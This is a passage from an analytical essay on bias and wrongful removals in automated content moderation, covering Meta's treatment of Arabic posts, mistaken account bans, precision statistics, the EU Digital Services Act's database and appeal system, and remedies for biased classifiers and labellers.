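Automation accounts for part of the difference. Meta's systems detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones before anyone reported them. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's policies on terrorist organisations and to its having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The cause of the wrong removals is less certain. BSR thought that the Arabic classifiers might make more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic, and that posts might have reached reviewers who did not know the dialect. It asked Meta to investigate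 both.

Other causes had little to do with classifiers. A worker at an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid a hashtag people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta's rules also banned praise of designated terrorist organisations, with no exception for their work as a government. Because Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break that rule, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would have removed more of their posts.

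BSR's comparison adjusts for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how much they posted or how often they broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted three times as much per person as Hebrew speakers during the crisis, a system with equal false positive rates would still have removed three times as many of their permitted posts per person. The finding shows that Arabic speakers lost more legitimate speech, which is a harm whatever the cause, but it does not show that the classifier was less accurate for them. BSR did not publish the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

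In its final response to the review, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gave no figures from before and after the change. It also dropped a recommendation to track how much hate targets each protected group, citing limited resources. Without that tracking, Meta cannot readily tell whether it leaves up more antisemitic or more anti-Muslim abuse.

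### Accounts banned over child exploitation

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 of them contacted the broadcaster. Meta had not told one of them, a 21-year-old Texan, which post broke the rules. She wondered whether software had misjudged her age and her friend's in a photo of them in bikini tops.

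Meta acknowledged a problem with wrongly banned Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied that there was a wider problem. It often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them. Some of the bans were wrong. For example, Instagram apologised to a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, and told him he had done nothing wrong.

The users infer that AI caused the bans. That is reasonable, since Instagram describes AI as central to its review process, but Ryan's case suggests that software is not always solely to blame. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his account and upheld the ban about a month before Instagram reversed it.

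The complaints cannot show how common the error was. More than 36,000 people had signed a petition about the bans, but anyone could sign it, and many wrongly banned users may never have heard of it. The complaints also don't show whether Meta banned some groups more often than others, because nobody compared the people affected with users in general.

Similar reports continued in 2026, and the petition passed 60,000 signatures, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, named after the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them, so the deletion may not be evidence of racial bias. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have recognised it correctly, and Meta's mistake was to punish the owner.

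It is also unclear whether people or software decide appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. Constantin describes the rejection of one business owner's appeal in March 2026 as automated. Meta's logs could show whether a person reviewed the appeal, but the owner cannot see them.

### Errors that Meta attributed to automation

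In the autumn of 2026, Meta blamed its software for several political errors. On 17 October, during a national day of action, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Meta first cited unusually high rates of posting and sharing. A day later it said that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

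Meta's admission is strong evidence that automation caused the suspension, but not that the system was politically biased, since a system that reacts to bursts of activity could suspend any account at the centre of a large event. To test for bias, an investigator would compare accounts with similar bursts of activity but different politics.

The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger in Brazil. President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts before the October election. It also complained that automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally.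 Bolsonaro later complained of unfair treatment too.

A technical error can still affect one side more than the other. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. As of early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

These cases occurred while Meta was replacing human reviewers with large language models. By June 2026 the models handled about half of review requests, Wallace writes, citing the Financial Times. Meta says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Some employees disagree. They told the Guardian that the models often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

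Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 10 of them on posts in a minority language. If the models make 15 mistakes on those posts and 72 on all the others, total mistakes fall by 13% while mistakes on the minority-language posts rise by half. Meta could resolve the question by publishing the comparison for each language. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research towards guidance for the industry, and that research was still under way in October.

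### Meta's precision figures

In December 2025, Meta began publishing its worldwide precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

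Meta also estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This is close to the overall false positive rate, because nearly all posts are permitted. The rate is low, but 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million wrong removals. The number of wrong removals can also jump. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled it for a very brief period in late 2025.

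Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This is much better than relying on complaints, because the sample includes users who never appealed. But Meta reports only one figure for each platform. A platform with 91% precision overall could have 93% precision on 900,000 removals from most users and 73% on 100,000 removals from speakers of one dialect.

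The labellers can also make the same mistakes as the original reviewers. If 30% of the removals in a dialect are wrong but the labellers recognise only half of those mistakes, Meta would record precision of 85% when the true figure is 70%. Meta sometimes has a third person settle disagreements, but this helps only if one of the three understands the dialect.

The published figures also do not separate software's errors from human ones. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) includes wrong removals by both human reviewers and software in its count. An increase after a new model is introduced might therefore come from the model, staff departures or a change in the mix of posts.

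### The EU database and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. Each entry records the kind of restriction, the rule or law the platform applied, whether software found the content, and whether software made the decision.

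Researchers can use the database to compare platforms, track a category of removals over time, or count the decisions a company describes as fully automated. A sudden rise in automated removals for hate speech would be a good reason to investigate, but researchers could not tell from the database whether the removals were wrong, because the entries do not contain the posts.

The database is even less useful for comparing groups. It does not record the author's race, religion or dialect. A platform can give the language of a post, but the code for Arabic covers Palestinian, Moroccan and Iraqi speakers. In the example of a million posts, the database would hold 19,890 entries, and a researcher could not tell which 2,880 came from the dialect group. It would also omit the posts that stayed up, which are needed to calculate either error rate.

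Platforms report how many decisions they reverse after complaints. A reversal is usually good evidence of a mistake, but the number of reversals depends on who appeals. Suppose that 10% of most users whose posts are wrongly removed appeal, and the platform restores 80% of the appealed posts. In the dialect group, only 4% appeal, perhaps because they expect to lose, and reviewers restore only half of the appealed posts because they misread the dialect. Then 8% of most wrongly moderated users get their posts back, compared with 2% in the dialect group.

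| | Most users | Dialect group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 8,910 | 1,980 |
| Appeals | 891 | 79 |
| Posts restored | 713 | 40 |
| Restored posts as a share of all removals | 4.2% | 1.4% |

The system removes the dialect group's permitted posts at twice the rate, but the reversal figures make it look three times as accurate for that group. Penalties can also last longer for people who do not appeal. BSR found that penalties from wrong removals in May 2021 stayed on the accounts of users who had not appealed.

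A sound comparison needs a random sample of posts as users published them, including those the platform later removed. The platform could invite a random selection of users to state their ethnicity, religion and first language for the audit, and keep the answers away from the moderation system. Speakers of each dialect would then judge whether the posts broke the rules, without knowing what the software had decided. The auditor would need about 2,300 rule-abiding posts from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%.

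Since October 2025, researchers vetted by regulators can ask the largest platforms for unpublished data to study risks in the EU, including risks to fundamental rights. A platform may have no information about users' ethnicity or dialect, in which case the researchers would have to recruit volunteers from each group and ask them to share their posts and removal notices. Users who have had trouble with moderation may be more likely to volunteer, so the researchers should recruit volunteers before asking about removals.

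## Why moderation systems are biased, and how to repair the model and the appeal

If auditors find that a platform wrongly removes posts in one dialect at twice the usual rate, the platform still has to find out why. It may have trained its model on an unbalanced set of posts, or hired labellers who misread the dialect. It may also have a rule against something harmless that speakers of the dialect often write, in which case a more accurate model would not help them.

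### Words that occur mostly in abuse

An early classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high abuse score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3% / 0.5%), and a model that predicted abuse from that word alone would usually have been right.

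A moderation model can be biased even if every label is correct. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) suggests that the bias could come from prejudice among the labellers, the makeup of a site's users, or the way comments are chosen for labelling. For example, a developer who finds comments to label by searching for insults will collect many attacks on Muslims and few posts in which Muslims discuss their holidays.

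The obvious repair is to add harmless examples to the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages containing the affected words, matched to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They tested the retrained model on sentence templates and added up the gaps between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages raised the total slightly, so the reduction depended on which passages were added. On ordinary comments, the retrained model distinguished toxic from harmless about as well as before.

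The model's rates of missed abuse also became more even across the words, which is reassuring but does not show that the model missed less abuse in total. Most of the original disparity remained, and the method only helps with words the developer thinks to list.

### Whose reading becomes the label

Labellers can also add bias. In several widely used tweet datasets, they marked African American English as offensive more often than other English. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to classify tweets by African Americans as offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five labelled tweet datasets and found systematic racial bias in all five, so the bias is unlikely to come from one careless team of labellers.

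Developers often ask several people to label each post and keep only the majority's answer. Suppose a tenth of the labellers speak a dialect, and only 5% of them would call a certain friendly greeting in that dialect offensive, but 60% of the other labellers would. A randomly chosen labeller then calls it offensive 54.5% of the time. With three labellers per post, the majority gets the label wrong 57% of the time. Adding labellers from the same pool raises the error rate, to about 66% with 21 per post. A majority of three dialect speakers would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

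The final dataset records only the label "offensive", so the model cannot learn that the people who understood the greeting disagreed. An auditor who later tests the model against the same labels will count its mistakes as correct.

Labellers' ratings can vary with their beliefs as well as their knowledge of a dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated posts containing anti-Black language, African American English or vulgar words. More conservative participants, and those who scored highest on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If people like this label most of a platform's training data, its software may remove Black users' harmless posts and leave up abuse against them. These associations do not prove that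 the beliefs caused the ratings.

One remedy is to tell labellers which dialect a tweet is probably in, or the likely race of its author. In an experiment published in 2019, labellers given this information called tweets in African American English offensive significantly less often. But more lenient labellers may also excuse real threats and insults in the dialect, which may target other people who speak it. Developers should therefore give labellers some posts that clearly break the rules and check that the labellers still mark them.

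Another remedy is to keep every labeller's answer, along with relevant facts such as the dialects they speak, and train the model to predict how each group would judge a post. The platform still has to decide whose judgement counts. A simple average gives a labeller with racist beliefs the same weight as anyone else. Removing a post only when most groups object would protect more harmless posts but leave up coded insults that only the people they target recognise. A more sensible rule is to let speakers of a dialect establish what a post means, then apply the written policy to that meaning. This requires more labellers and some personal information about them.

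### Languages with few examples or reviewers

A platform may have millions of labelled posts in English but very few in a smaller language, so it has less data to train its moderation software on in that language. It may also employ few people who know the language well enough to correct the software's mistakes. As a result, the platform may remove posts that follow its rules, leave up posts that break them, or both.

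There is some evidence that platforms miss abuse in Slovak. The civic association digiQ sent posts attacking Roma, gay people, migrants and religious minorities to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. The centre found that the post broke the platform's own hate speech rules in 84% of the cases where it saw the content (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). The vast majority of the disputes were about Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. Because digiQ chose which posts to send, the figure doesn't show how often platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, or whether they miss it more often than in English.

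A platform can partly compensate for uneven accuracy by setting a separate threshold for each language or dialect. In the earlier example of a million posts, the system wrongly removed 1,980 permitted posts in the minority dialect and missed 100 of the 1,000 that broke the rules. Suppose a higher threshold for the dialect halves the wrong removals to 990 but raises missed violations to 250. The dialect's false positive rate now matches everyone else's, but its speakers will probably see much of the extra abuse.

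That trade-off may be worthwhile for mild insults but not for threats, so the platform could raise the threshold only for insults and send borderline threats to a reviewer who speaks the dialect. The platform would also need to recognise the dialect reliably, which is hard in a five-word post. Changing a threshold can't help where there is no classifier, as was the case for hostile speech in Hebrew on Meta's platforms in May 2021. Of these repairs, only better training data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

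### Models that read the policy

Platforms that use a large language model to apply their written policy depend less on labelled posts. They can try to correct a known error by adding a sentence to the policy, such as "People may use reclaimed slurs about themselves", without collecting thousands of examples.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. It cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better than these models on complex problems, and that the models needed more time and computing power.

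A written policy does not remove the associations a model learned from its training text. Recent models still rated writers of African American English as less hireable. This suggests that dialect bias is not limited to the older classifiers, though judging a job applicant is a different task from judging whether a post is abusive.

Neither Meta's published comparison of language models with human reviewers nor the test of GPT-5.1 on tweets shows how often a language model wrongly removes real posts in African American English, so there is still no good evidence that the newer systems have solved the problem found in 2019.

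A platform should test each change to its policy by running the model on a random sample of posts with and without the change, then counting the posts wrongly flagged and wrongly allowed for each group. The exemption for reclaimed slurs, for example, might lead the model to allow slurs from attackers who pretend to belong to the group they are insulting, because it usually cannot determine who wrote a post.

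### Meta's rule on the word "shaheed"

The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and in some Muslim communities it is a first name or surname. Meta used to treat the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed the posts it became aware of. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* explains that the company did not remove the word by itself or when it referred to other people.

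Meta made no exception for news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation. Suppose a newspaper had posted, "Relatives called the gunman a shaheed, but police say he murdered four people", about a gunman on Meta's list. A perfectly accurate classifier would have removed the post because it broke the rule. A second reviewer applying the same rule would have confirmed the removal, and Meta would have counted it as correct when calculating precision. More balanced training data or better labellers would have made the software enforce the rule more consistently.

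Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals under its content rules than any other word or phrase. Meta began to reconsider its rule on the word in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the board for advice. The board delayed its opinion after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 to check that its advice would work in such a crisis, and published it in March 2024.

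The board found that the rule restricted speech disproportionately, especially for speakers of Arabic and of other languages that have borrowed the word. It advised Meta to remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the board said, Meta should allow news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

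Meta had proposed six signs of violence, including military language and references to arson or looting. It tested the board's shorter list on real posts from markets where people often use the word, and concluded that the list caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. On 2 July 2024 it agreed to adopt the change in full.

CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement by a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned that a looser rule could let through posts that promote terrorism. The concern is reasonable because some extremists do use the word "shaheed" to glorify killers. Meta's test is evidence against this concern, but Meta did not publish how many harmful posts the new rule would miss. Other rules still ban praise for attackers, so the risk depends on how well Meta enforces them.

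Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* cites an analysis by the board's data team, which found that the number of daily posts containing the word and with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. The increase may mean that the old rule had suppressed legitimate speech, but events in the Middle East could also have led more people to use the word. The figure excludes posts with smaller audiences, which include most of what ordinary people write, and does not show how many of the additional posts praised violence.

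Changing a rule also makes some of the old training data wrong. A classifier trained on Meta's past removals would have learned that "shaheed" beside a listed name is a violation, and would need new labels to unlearn it. Meta could give a language model the new rule the same day, but would still need to check that the model applied the exceptions.

The board also asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for this policy in a form comparable across languages. Meta replied that it did not intend to collect and share the data "due to a number of limitations". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Arabic speakers still lose more permitted posts under the new rule. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, called Meta's response vague and objected that the company still keeps its lists of dangerous people and banned phrases secret.

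### How a good appeal would work

Even with a sound rule and a good model, a platform will remove some permitted posts. It might, for example, mistake a friendly greeting in African American English for an insult. The removal notice should show the author the post, name the rule, quote the words that led to the removal and state whether software made the decision. Without this information, the author can only guess what to argue in an appeal, like the woman in Texas whom Meta banned without telling her which post had broken its rules.

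The post's author should then be able to explain what the greeting means, and someone who understands the dialect should review the post and record a judgement before seeing the software's score. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed a moderately biased system almost exactly, and a moderator with a few seconds per post may do the same.

If the author wins the appeal, the platform should restore the post and cancel every penalty that followed from its removal. It should also look for other posts it removed because of the same phrase, since many of their authors will not have appealed.

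Reversed decisions are useful training data because they supply harmless examples of the words and dialects that the model misclassifies. But they come only from people who appeal. In the earlier example, the dialect group had 18% of the wrong removals but only 5% of the restored posts. A model retrained on those reversals would learn mainly from other people's posts. To correct this, the platform should also have competent reviewers check a random sample of removals from each group, including posts that no one appealed.

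Wrongly rejected appeals can make the problem worse when a platform trains its software on human reviewers' decisions, as Meta does. In the same example, reviewers wrongly rejected 39 of the dialect group's 79 valid appeals. Adding those decisions to the training data would give the model 39 more harmless posts labelled as abuse.

People who report abuse also need a way to appeal. Otherwise the platform gets appeals only from users who want it to remove less, and retraining on their successful appeals could make the software miss more abuse.

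### What users in the European Union can demand

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU most of these steps as legal rights. All but the smallest platforms must give reasons for a decision and let the user complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, so software alone cannot make them. The act does not explicitly require a reviewer who speaks the user's dialect.

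A user who disagrees with the result can go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body outside the platform. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven such bodies existed in September 2026. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The platform must cooperate with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

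These rights have been hard to use. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the reporting, complaint and dispute procedures of very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced changes that Meta is legally bound to make to Facebook and Instagram within four months (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). This should help someone whose greeting a reviewer has misunderstood, if the reviewer reads the explanation. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

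### What the overturn rates mean

Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome, according to Maynard's analysis of their reports, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, so the average is a poor guide to any one platform.

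The share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses doesn't measure its error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, including 100,000 that its rules permitted. If 10% of the users with permitted posts appeal, and 2% of the other users do, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 18,000 unjustified ones. Even if it decides them all correctly, it will reverse 36% of the appealed decisions, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. It will also leave 90,000 wrong removals in place.

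The outside bodies' figures need even more careful reading. Maynard found that these bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, and suggested that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously. Default decisions are another likely reason. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without seeing it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 72% of its decisions were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of cases overall, but 59% of those in which the centre saw the content.

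| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed, all rules | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Post left up, all rules | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Post left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The table does not prove that platforms miss hate speech more often than they wrongly remove posts as hate speech, because different people bring the two kinds of dispute. Three civil society groups, including digiQ, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and they know the rules well enough to choose strong cases. Most people who dispute a removal are probably defending their own post.

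The platforms also influence the sample by deciding which content to send. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, so the 35% in the last row may not be typical. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes over Meta's bans for alleged child sexual abuse material.

Winning an appeal may change nothing. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the others or not replied, and in most cases the abusive post stayed online. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then most people who would ever see a post have probably seen it.

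Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of online platforms, blame some of the system's problems on the lack of fees for users. The idea came partly from a laboratory experiment in which independent review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee and got it back if they won. Without a fee, Sullivan and colleagues argue, the system encourages many disputes instead of better decisions. A fee would probably reduce weak complaints, but it could also discourage people who already expect to lose, such as speakers of a dialect that reviewers often misread. Platforms in the experiment also had to obey the decisions, unlike in the current system. Requiring platforms to send the disputed content for review and explain each refusal to comply would be a better first step than charging users.

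No published overturn rates are broken down by users' ethnicity, religion or dialect. The dispute bodies could invite users to state their first language and dialect, then publish the results for each group, with default decisions listed separately. Those figures would cover only people who appealed, but a platform could use them to find which dialects its reviewers most often misread.
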